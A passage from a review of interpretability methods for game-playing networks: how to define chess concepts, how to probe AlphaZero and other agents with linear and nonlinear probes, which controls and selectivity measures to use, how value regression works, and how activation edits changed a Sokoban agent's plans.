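"Mine", "theirs" and "empty" are now the usual labels, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses them to study how the network combines a square with its state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that recovering the correct board from a network reveals little about whether it has learned how boards change. They measured how far Othello-GPT's activations moved from one turn to the next. That distance distinguished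 illegal moves from legal ones with an AUC of 0.68.

### Strategies as regions in a space

Strategies such as a king attack involve several qualities at once and develop over many moves. Banaee and Lowry (2026), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, propose defining them geometrically. They score each position on seven qualities, in three groups:

- Territory covers control of the four central squares and flow, which is how well the pieces coordinate.
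- Force covers material, mobility (the number of legal moves) and space (pieces advanced into the opponent's half).
- Conflict covers pressure, which counts attacks on enemy pieces weighted by their value, and vulnerability.

The seven scores place each position at a point in a space, and a game is a path through that space. White and Black get separate paths, because the same position can be an attack for one and a crisis for the other. A strategy is a set of regions in the space. Space domination, for example, covers points that score high on both control and space. Banaee and Lowry build a dynamic concept from static ones by recognising a strategy when the path stays inside its regions for consecutive moves and heads towards their centre.

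They tried three strategies (king attack, positional sacrifice and space domination) and described two test games. In Tal–Hecht (1962), White's path approached the king-attack region after move 15 and stayed inside for three moves. In Petrosian–Pachman (1961), White's path approached the positional-sacrifice region after White gave up a rook for a lesser piece, and stayed for two moves after move 13. Both results matched the published comments on the games.

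This kind of definition is useful because a reader can see which quality caused a position to count. But the evidence for these regions is thin. Banaee and Lowry set the boundaries by hand, and two games can't show how often the method finds a king attack that isn't there. The written definitions are also inconsistent, since one passage describes a king attack as having low vulnerability and another requires high vulnerability. Finally, the work is about games rather than agents, so researchers who want to explain an agent would still have to test whether its network encodes the regions or the qualities behind them.

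### Checking a definition

A simple check is to ask several strong players to label the same items independently. Gerdes and Gränsmark (2010) needed to know which openings were aggressive for *Strategic Behavior across Gender*, their study of risk-taking in 1.4 million chess games. According to ChessBase's *Beauty Queens and Battling Knights*, eight players rated between 2000 and 2600 classified 500 opening codes as aggressive, solid or neutral. An opening counted as aggressive or solid only if at least six of the eight agreed.

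This is a fairly strict rule. If the players had chosen among the three labels at random, six or more would have agreed on "aggressive" or "solid" for about 4% of the codes, or 20 of the 500. Even when the labelers agree, an opening label can't show whether a player attacked or defended for the rest of the game, and the opponent helped choose the opening.

Testing a rule on positions with known answers catches more obvious mistakes. As printed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the rule for doubled pawns is true if a file contains "one or more pawns" of a given colour, but doubled pawns are two or more. By this rule, White has doubled pawns in position A, where no file has more than one White pawn. This one example is enough to reveal the mistake, which may be only in the description, not in the code.

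A subtler case comes from Othello. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines a disc as stable if no later move can flip it. The paper's code marks a disc as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by eight stable discs. These rules ignore colour. Suppose Black has a disc on the corner a1, White has one next to it on b1, and c1 is empty. The code marks White's disc as stable, but Black can flip it by playing c1. A network feature that matched these labels perfectly would therefore not match stability. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features they found may reflect edge and corner patterns rather than stability.

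Changing each cut-off slightly is also a useful check on whether the results depend on it. Chess Programming Wiki's *CPW-Engine eval* shows the code a small engine uses to score attacks on the enemy king. The score is zero if the attacking side has fewer than two attackers or no queen. Removing both queens from position A would reduce White's score to zero, even though the knight and bishop would still attack f7 and h7. This rule is sensible for an engine because an attack without a queen is usually less dangerous, but a researcher who used the score to measure aggression would be adopting that judgement too.

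Some cut-offs also depend on the data. *EAS-Tool V6.0 released* (Pohl, 2025) adds a bonus for early sacrifices, defined as those made before half the average length of the wins in the database. If wins last 80 moves on average, a sacrifice on move 35 earns the bonus, but if they last 60 it doesn't. The same game could therefore get a different label in another database. The sacrifice in position A is just as sensitive to the choice of cut-off, because White is only two points behind after Black's reply, and a rule that required three would not count it.

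Researchers can also train probes for several definitions of the same word, but they should report all the results. If they try ten versions of "compactness" and publish only the one with the highest probe score, some of that score will be luck.

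## Testing whether the network encodes a concept

Once a rule gives every position a value, researchers can train probes to test whether the network encodes the concept. A layer cannot add information that the network's input lacks; it can only make information easier to access. The 2021 preprint of the McGrath study compares this to encryption, since an encrypted image contains the same information as the original, but people can only understand the original. A linear probe therefore tests whether a concept is accessible through a weighted sum of the layer's activations.

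### The AlphaZero experiment

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero's chess network in five steps, and other researchers have since reused their method.

1. *Collect positions.* They removed duplicates from the positions in their 100,000 human games. Otherwise a common opening position could end up in both the training and the test data, and a probe could simply remember the answer.
2. *Split the positions.* Besides its training positions, each numerical concept had 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. The yes-or-no concepts needed as many positions with the concept as without it, because otherwise a probe for a concept present in 2% of positions could be right 98% of the time by always answering "no".
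3. *Train a probe on one layer.* Training minimises the average squared error plus the penalty on large weights, which helps to keep a probe with 16,384 weights from fitting accidents of the training positions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. They tried two or three values of $\lambda$ for each probe and kept the one that worked best on the tuning positions.

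4. *Score the probe on the test positions.* For numerical concepts the score is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_n (c_n-\hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n-\bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}_n$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

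5. *Repeat for every concept, every layer and many stages of training.* AlphaZero's training lasted a million steps, and McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network along the way. The scores for one concept form a grid, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. They call a picture of this grid a what-when-where plot, because it shows what the network encodes, when in training it appears and where in the network it is.

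The probes always used the same human games. AlphaZero's own games would have changed as it improved, so a higher probe score might have come from the change in positions rather than a change in the network.

An $r^2$ score is easier to understand as a typical error. Suppose Stockfish's total scores on the test positions have a standard deviation of two pawns. An $r^2$ of 0.75 then means the probe's mean squared error is a quarter of the variance of those scores, so its typical error is $\sqrt{0.25}\times 2=1$ pawn.

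### What the probes found

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score surprisingly well. The probes' own score was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and was above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. It levelled off at about 128,000 steps.

Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, its policy shifted from treating all opening moves as roughly equal to preferring standard ones. McGrath and colleagues had saved versions of AlphaZero play each other and showed the games to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, before he had seen the probe results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought this was mainly because the later version had a solid grasp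 of what pieces are worth. He thought the next improvements came mostly from a better understanding of king safety. His comments make it less likely that the sudden rise in scores is an artefact of the method, though they don't confirm any particular probe. A second training run also produced very similar plots.

Scores for threat-related concepts rose gradually through the early layers, probably because each layer combines information only from nearby squares. A bishop's long diagonal therefore takes several layers to compute, and probes on the first layers can detect that a queen is in danger only when the attacker is close. The score for the mate threat concept kept rising through the whole network. Recognising a mate threat requires working out what the opponent could do next, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without help from the search.

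The scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's version of the material difference, however, peaked in an early layer of well-trained networks and then dropped sharply. The network may use these values for further calculations and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, probing only the last layer would have missed them. The simpler material difference, which only counts pieces, became easier to predict in later layers. This suggests that later layers still represent material but no longer value it as Stockfish does.

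A few concepts scored close to zero everywhere. Many of the lowest scores were for pawn concepts, such as the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights partly explains these low scores, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board and a probe needs many weights to track them all. A low score for a pawn concept is therefore weak evidence that the network does not encode it.

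### The same test on small boards

Training an agent like AlphaZero is too expensive for most research groups, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents to play chess on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. They probed the agents for four yes-or-no concepts: having a material advantage, being able to capture the opponent's queen, a mate threat, and being in check. No archive of human games exists for boards this small, so they took positions from games between saved versions of their own agents. For each concept, they used 250,000 positions where it was present and 250,000 where it was absent.

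The 4×5 agent encoded material advantage first, then the capturable queen after about 30 rounds of training and the mate threat after about 50. AlphaZero also encoded material early. However, the 4×5 agent encoded check only weakly, even by the end of training. This is odd, because a player in check has very few legal moves, and the agent seemed to play extremely well. It drew almost all its games against itself, and Hammersborg and Strümke had calculated that perfect play on this board leads to a draw. A strong agent may not need a concept that seems essential to people, but the probes were all linear, so the agent might have encoded check nonlinearly.

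They don't mention removing duplicate positions, which McGrath and colleagues did. Games on a board as small as 4×5 probably repeat positions often, so some of the probes' accuracy could come from remembering positions.

Surprisingly, probes could detect material advantage and mate threats in the 6×6 agent's network before the agent had played any training games. A high probe score for either concept after training would therefore be poor evidence that the agent had learned that concept from training.

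### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned. Researchers check for this by repeating the test with something changed.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high control score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Trains the probe on the network's input instead of a layer | The concept is easy to read directly from the board |
| Untrained network | Uses a network with random weights | Almost any network of this design would make the concept readable |
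| Network before game training | Uses the agent's starting point, if it had already learned something else | The agent already encoded the concept |
| Random targets | Replaces the concept's value with a random number for each position | The test data have leaked into training, or there is a bug |
| Shuffled labels | Swaps the real labels between positions at random, many times | The real score could be luck |
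| Control task | Gives each recurring item, such as a word, a fixed random label | The probe is able to memorise |

The what-when-where plots include the first two controls automatically, because the input is layer 0 and the untrained network is step 0. The untrained network is a useful control because even random weights give a probe many new combinations of the input to use. AlphaZero's input contains 7,616 numbers, while each layer has 16,384 activations. For most of the concepts tested in AlphaZero, scores were low on both the input and the untrained network, so the higher scores after training must come from training itself.

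Some agents don't start from random weights. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by reinforcement learning. The models chose the best move at most 8% of the time before training and between 27% and 76% of the time afterwards, depending on the model and set-up. Nagar and Tan also probed one of the models, before and after training, on every position that can arise in the game.

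| Property of the position | AUC before game training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whether the position is legal | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced win or a need to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Probing only the trained model would have made the first three scores look like an impressive result of training, but the language model could already read these properties from a written description of the board before it was trained on the game. The score for the strategic situation had plenty of room to improve but didn't, even though the model played much better after training. Training did change which properties accounted for the largest differences between activations. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became more prominent and whose turn it was became less so.

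The models may still have learned something about strategy despite these results. Nagar and Tan read the activations in only 11 of the 28 layers and only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything the models worked out later while writing their reasoning.

They also shuffled the labels 999 times and retrained the probe each time. For the strategic situation, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.651 with the real labels, while the best shuffle reached 0.56. The real score is low but clearly not due to chance. Nagar and Tan argue that the shuffles also show that the probe can't reach a high score just by fitting its training data. This doesn't follow, because they scored the probes on positions outside the training data. Shuffled labels are unpredictable there, so even a probe that had memorised every training position would do no better than chance.

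The random targets in the AlphaZero study have the same limitation. McGrath and colleagues found zero scores on these targets, which rules out leaks and bugs but not a probe that memorises.

### Selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe a control that does measure memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises well will score high on the control task.

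Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared several kinds of probe on the same layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, and it could memorise nearly all the meaningless labels. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the language model encodes parts of speech.

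Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise. Similarly, the location of every piece could be easy to read from an early layer of a chess network, so comparing layers by accuracy could be misleading.

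Selectivity is still a standard measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends it, but describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This omits the important requirement that an item keep the same label whenever it appears. Chess positions rarely repeat, so a control task for chess needs to base its labels on something smaller that does. For example, a researcher could randomly assign yes or no to each of the 64 squares, then label each position by the square White's king is on. A probe that learned these labels well would be able to memorise arbitrary facts about a piece's location.

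Hewitt and Liang's method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave the wrong result. The paper tests a method that extracts the information by prompting the language model itself. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone learns the random labels, because the language model's own computation may help.

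*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes another approach, scoring a probe by how short a message could convey the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer message, even if its final accuracy is high. According to the paper, this measure depends less on how researchers tune the probe. McGrath and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement on their own method.

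### Simple and complex probes

Selectivity seems to favour linear probes, but a linear probe can also miss information that is there. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input was a chess position written as 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The narrow layer had only 32 activations, from which the network reproduced the position with 99.73% accuracy.

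This design lets the researchers know what the narrow layer contains, because everything in the reproduced position must have passed through its 32 activations. If the output shows whether White has a queen, the narrow layer must contain this information too. Pálsson and Björnsson probed both layers during training for two concepts: whether White has a queen, and whether that queen is on its starting square. At the output, probe accuracy kept rising or was already at 100%. At the narrow layer, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell. A researcher using only this probe would have concluded that the network was losing information about the queen when it was getting better at storing it. A probe that was itself a small neural network followed the true trend much more closely.

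A linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes. Suppose a network stores the queen's location in a single activation, which is 1 if the queen is on d1, 2 if there is no queen, and 3 if the queen is on d8. The activation determines whether there is a queen, but a linear probe on one number can only predict a queen on one side of a cut-off, and no cut-off separates 1 and 3 from 2. A neural network used as the probe can learn to predict a queen for both 1 and 3.

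Pálsson and Björnsson admit that the experiment is somewhat contrived. Compressing 768 numbers into 32 forces the network to pack information tightly, whereas each of AlphaZero's layers is larger than its input. The problem is probably more serious for Stockfish's small neural network. Even in a large network, though, a low score from a linear probe is not good evidence that a concept is missing.

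Neither a linear probe nor a more complex one is safe on its own, so it makes sense to train both and compare their scores. For the strategic situation in noughts and crosses, Nagar and Tan found that replacing a linear probe with a neural network raised the AUC from about 0.69 to 0.75 before game training, and from about 0.68 to 0.73 after. The choice of probe therefore makes little difference to their conclusion. When the gap is large, a control task can help to show whether the complex probe found something the linear probe missed or just memorised more. Complex probes also need more data, which is why Pálsson and Björnsson used a million positions when they probed Stockfish.

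### Reading a score

McGrath and colleagues point out that no value of $r^2$ marks the point at which a network has a concept, and they put more weight on changes in $r^2$ than on its level. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 over a few layers is good evidence that those layers compute something related to the concept, whereas an $r^2$ that stays at 0.7 from the input onward shows only that the concept is easy to read from the board.

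A high score can also come from a confounder, a property that tends to occur together with the concept. Suppose 80% of positions with a bishop pair come from the first 20 moves, but only 30% of positions without one do. A probe could ignore the bishops and answer "yes" whenever the game is in its first 20 moves. It would be right for 80% of the positions with the pair and 70% of those without, which is 75% overall and a score of 0.5. AlphaZero's input includes a move counter. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal the problem, because bishop pairs are more common early in those games too.

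A more careful shuffle of the labels can expose a probe that scores well by detecting something other than the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faces a similar problem with language models that write out their reasoning step by step. Its probes predict which activations from the reasoning would be enough for the model to solve the task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early an activation comes. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same point in the reasoning, so a control probe can learn only that early activations do better. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

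In the bishop example, a researcher would shuffle the labels separately within the first 20 moves and within the rest of the game. A probe trained on the shuffled labels would still be 75% accurate, so only accuracy above 75% would count as evidence that the network encodes the bishop pair. This control works only if the researcher has already thought of the confounder.

When a composite concept such as Stockfish's threats score is hard to predict, the probe's mistakes can be more informative than its overall accuracy. McGrath and colleagues found the twelve positions with a capturable black queen by examining the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, had a squared error in the top 0.05%. These were about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, and the twelve were all those in which the prediction was too favourable to White.

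Random errors would not have this pattern. McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and they didn't adjust the cut-off. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the outliers were close together, which also suggests they have something in common inside the network.

The analysis is fairly small, covering only the most extreme errors for one concept. Positions with a capturable queen might also be common among the smaller errors or the accurate predictions. Comparing the probe's average error on all such positions with its average error elsewhere would show how much of the disagreement the queen explains.

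### Unfamiliar positions and deeper layers

A probe may work only on the kind of position used to train it. Lomasov and colleagues tested this with their 240 positions from Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in shuffled order. Experts rated above 2200 labelled the positions, 40 for each of the six concepts. The network is rated 2750 in ordinary chess but plays much closer to amateur level in Chess960. The researchers trained three kinds of probe and tried four combinations of training and test data.

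| Concept (sparse linear probe) | Ordinary chess only | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| Centre control | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 76% |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points for every concept when the probe was applied to Chess960. Training on Chess960 didn't consistently help, and it noticeably reduced accuracy for kingside pawn advances and open files. Lomasov and colleagues think these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that 40 examples per concept are very few for training a probe. The small sample probably also explains why their neural network probes were the least accurate, at 57% to 67% in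 ordinary chess.

The most striking result is that probes were generally less accurate in deeper layers. The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy was often about 80% to 85% in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. For pawn play in the centre, the accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess and tested on Chess960 fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess in a human way and that the representations become increasingly "alien" in layers closer to the choice of a move.

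The fall in accuracy seems real, but that explanation is only one of several. Their main results have no raw-input or untrained-network control, so the early layers may score well simply because the pieces are still easy to locate there. The activations are also those for the move the network chose, and by layer 15 they may mostly represent how good that move is. In AlphaZero, scores for threats and imbalance fell with depth, but those for most concepts levelled off after about layer 10, and the mate threat score kept rising. In the Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues studied, probes predicted commentators' words best from the later layers. Human concepts therefore don't always fade with depth, and when they do, probing can't show whether the network has stopped using them or has already used them to choose a move.

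## Testing whether the agent uses the concept and how much it matters

A network can encode a concept without acting on it. Jiao and colleagues found a clear case in Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one, with nothing else changed. The network chose the best move 14% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time at 1800 to 1999. Probes for the 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and for a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about 0.6 points across the eleven rating settings.

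In 93.6% of the positions with these blunders, the low-rated move failed to deal with at least one concept on the list that the high-rated move dealt with. For example, if a piece is under threat, a probe can read the threat from the low-rated network's activations about as easily as from the high-rated network's, but the low-rated network leaves the piece where it is.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in neural networks, distinguishes correlational evidence that something inside the network varies with a property from causal evidence that changing only that thing changes the output as predicted. Probes give only correlational evidence. Researchers have four main ways to go further, which this section covers roughly from weakest to strongest. Behavioural tests and value regression observe what the agent does, while changing activations and removing a concept from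 training change the agent itself.

### Behavioural tests in Hex

A behavioural test puts the agent in a position where it succeeds only if it applies a given concept. Lovering and colleagues combined such tests with probes to study a Hex agent that Andy Jones had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. Playing first, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a leading Hex program, though a perfect first player would win every game.

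Their nine concepts fall into four groups.

| Group | Concepts | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Two groups of pieces can connect whatever the opponent does |
| Edge | Edge templates | A piece can connect to the edge whatever the opponent does |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | A defender can hold off a chain advancing along an edge, or a piece already in its path lets the attacker break through |
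| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Filling the cell is pointless |

They generated 2,500 boards for each concept, using about 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. They made boards without the concept by moving the template's pieces to random cells, so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. They also made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the template is connected to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, it isn't connected to them, and using it helps the player but doesn't win the game outright.

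Where Hewitt and Liang used random labels as a control, Lovering and colleagues kept the real labels but rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its bridges no longer connect anything in Hex. If probes did equally well on scrambled boards, their success would have little to do with the game. Selectivity, here the gap in accuracy between real and scrambled boards, was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. Probes worked best on the final layers for short-term concepts and on the middle layers for long-term ones, possibly because short-term concepts bear directly on the next move.

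The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. The test for the bridge works like this:

1. The researchers place two black pieces in a bridge at a random spot on the board. Call the two empty cells between them A and B.
2. They connect one of the pieces to the top edge and the other to the bottom edge. Black now only has to join the two pieces to win.
3. They build white chains from the left and right edges up to the bridge. White now only has to fill both A and B to win.
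4. They add just enough other pieces to make the position legal.
5. White plays A.
6. The agent moves for Black. If it plays B, its chain runs from top to bottom and it wins. If it plays anywhere else, White plays B and wins.

The tests include white chains because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position from the agent's own games, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win. The agent rated most of its possible moves above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, and in 49 of 100 continuations it took more moves than it needed. An observer might have concluded that it had missed the bridges. When Lovering and colleagues left out the white chains, the pass rate fell, probably because the agent had no incentive to win quickly.

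By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. Its results began to improve about halfway through training, first for the full agent, with search, and then for the policy alone. Lovering and colleagues counted the first improvement as a rise of 5% over the starting value. By this measure, the agent's results improved before the probes did for most concepts, though both levelled off near the end. The ladder concepts were an exception because probes could detect them easily. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and the network then learns it by training to match the search.

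The agent's early successes may have come from search rather than from the bridge concept. In step 6, a program that looks one move ahead for each side can find that every move except B loses, without knowing what a bridge is. The agent's search made 64 passes per move, which may be enough to do the same. The full agent's success is therefore weak evidence that it uses the concept. The policy's later success is better evidence, because the policy can't look ahead by trying moves.

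The negative concepts needed a different test, since no single move proves that a player recognises a dead cell. Lovering and colleagues had the agent play against itself from a board with a dead or captured cell, and counted a failure if it ever filled that cell. Even the fully trained agent failed about a quarter of these tests. Probes also detected these concepts less well than most others. But a wasted move doesn't change the result once a game is decided, so the agent may have had no reason to learn to avoid dead cells. That explanation is much less plausible for failures on the bridge test, which lose the game.

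In all of the positive tests, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could pass by learning the single rule "block that chain". Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the pass rates differed between concepts, although not by much. They also didn't check whether the agent misused a concept on the same boards where a probe failed to find it. Their evidence linking encoding to use is mostly that both improved during the same training run.

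### Predicting the network's evaluation

Value regression tests ordinary positions instead of specially built ones. Researchers compute the concepts' values for many positions and fit a simple formula that predicts the network's own estimate of the result. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the formula is

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

where $c$ is the list of concept values, $w$ has one weight for each concept, $b$ is a constant, and $\tanh$ squeezes the sum into the same range as AlphaZero's value output. Unlike a probe, this formula doesn't use the activations at all.

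The simplest version has five concepts: the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight. A player with an extra knight but two fewer pawns would have a sum of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and a predicted value of about 0.20. With these weights, a knight would be worth about three pawns to the network.

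McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula to 100,000 positions for each saved version of AlphaZero and tested it on 30,000 others, using only positions where the piece counts differed. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error consistently gave piece weights that were too low. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values that chess beginners learn. AlphaZero had never been given those values, so this is good evidence that its evaluation depends on material in much the way a human player's does.

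They then fitted the formula to six Stockfish 8 scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. They first divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, which is also when probes started to find many concepts in the network. Space came late and had a fairly low weight. This order agrees with Kramnik's impression of the games.

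Stockfish allows a more direct comparison, because version 14.1 could evaluate a position with either its neural network or its old hand-written formula. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* applies both to 100,000 positions. The two evaluations gave the pieces similar values, close to the textbook ones. But a weighted sum of the thirteen hand-written scores explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation.

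The study also estimates how much each score contributes, using Shapley values. Imagine adding the scores to the formula one at a time and noting how much $r^2$ rises with each. The order matters, because material and imbalance overlap and whichever comes first gets the credit for what they share. A score's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Here are eight of the thirteen:

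| Score | Hand-written evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (marks down endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Shapley values should add up to the $r^2$ of the whole formula. The thirteen values for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1.00, as they should, but those for the network add up to 0.75, which doesn't fit with an $r^2$ of "less than half". The ranking of the concepts is probably more reliable than the values themselves.

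King safety had a contribution of only 0.019, but the network probably has its own way of judging it, which Stockfish's old hand-written definition doesn't match. In positions where the network and the old evaluation strongly favoured opposite sides, the network seemed to judge attacks on the king better. The hand-written score often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The network also recognised forks and promotion threats that the old evaluation would have needed a search to find. The low contribution therefore shows only that one definition of king safety is a poor guide to the network's evaluation. The evidence that the network judges these attacks better is weaker than the numerical results, because it comes from inspecting positions by hand.

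A high weight doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. The side that is winning usually has more mobile pieces, so the value output could rise with mobility even if the network never computed mobility. The formula also adds each concept's effect separately, so it misses interactions between concepts, such as an exposed king mattering much more when the opponent has a queen. It covers only the value output, so it can miss a concept that affects the agent's moves through the policy.

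### Changing activations

If a concept affects an agent's moves, changing the concept should change the moves. Chess concepts are hard to change one at a time by changing the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so researchers can't remove "the queen can be captured" from this position without adding "in check". They can instead change the activations that seem to represent the concept. However, the changed activations may be unlike any the network would produce by itself, in which case its later layers may produce meaningless results.

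Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no search algorithm or explicit model of the game, so any planning has to happen in the activations of its three-layer network, which runs three rounds of computation before each move.

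Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and tested two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both concepts describe what the agent will do, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching it finish a level. They labelled 3,000 games to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. Each layer of the network keeps the 8×8 layout of the board, with 32 activations per square. A probe that used only one square's activations predicted the labels far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square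 in that square's activations.

This made it possible to edit the plan square by square. The probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$, such as "left" or "never", and its score for that label is $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the square's activations. Bush and colleagues added the weights themselves to the activations:

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The last term is always positive, so the label's score goes up. For example, with two activations $g = (0.5, 1)$ and weights $w_k = (1, -2)$, the score starts at −1.5. Adding the weights to the activations gives $(1.5, -1)$ and a score of 3.5.

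The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the "never" weights to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

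| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

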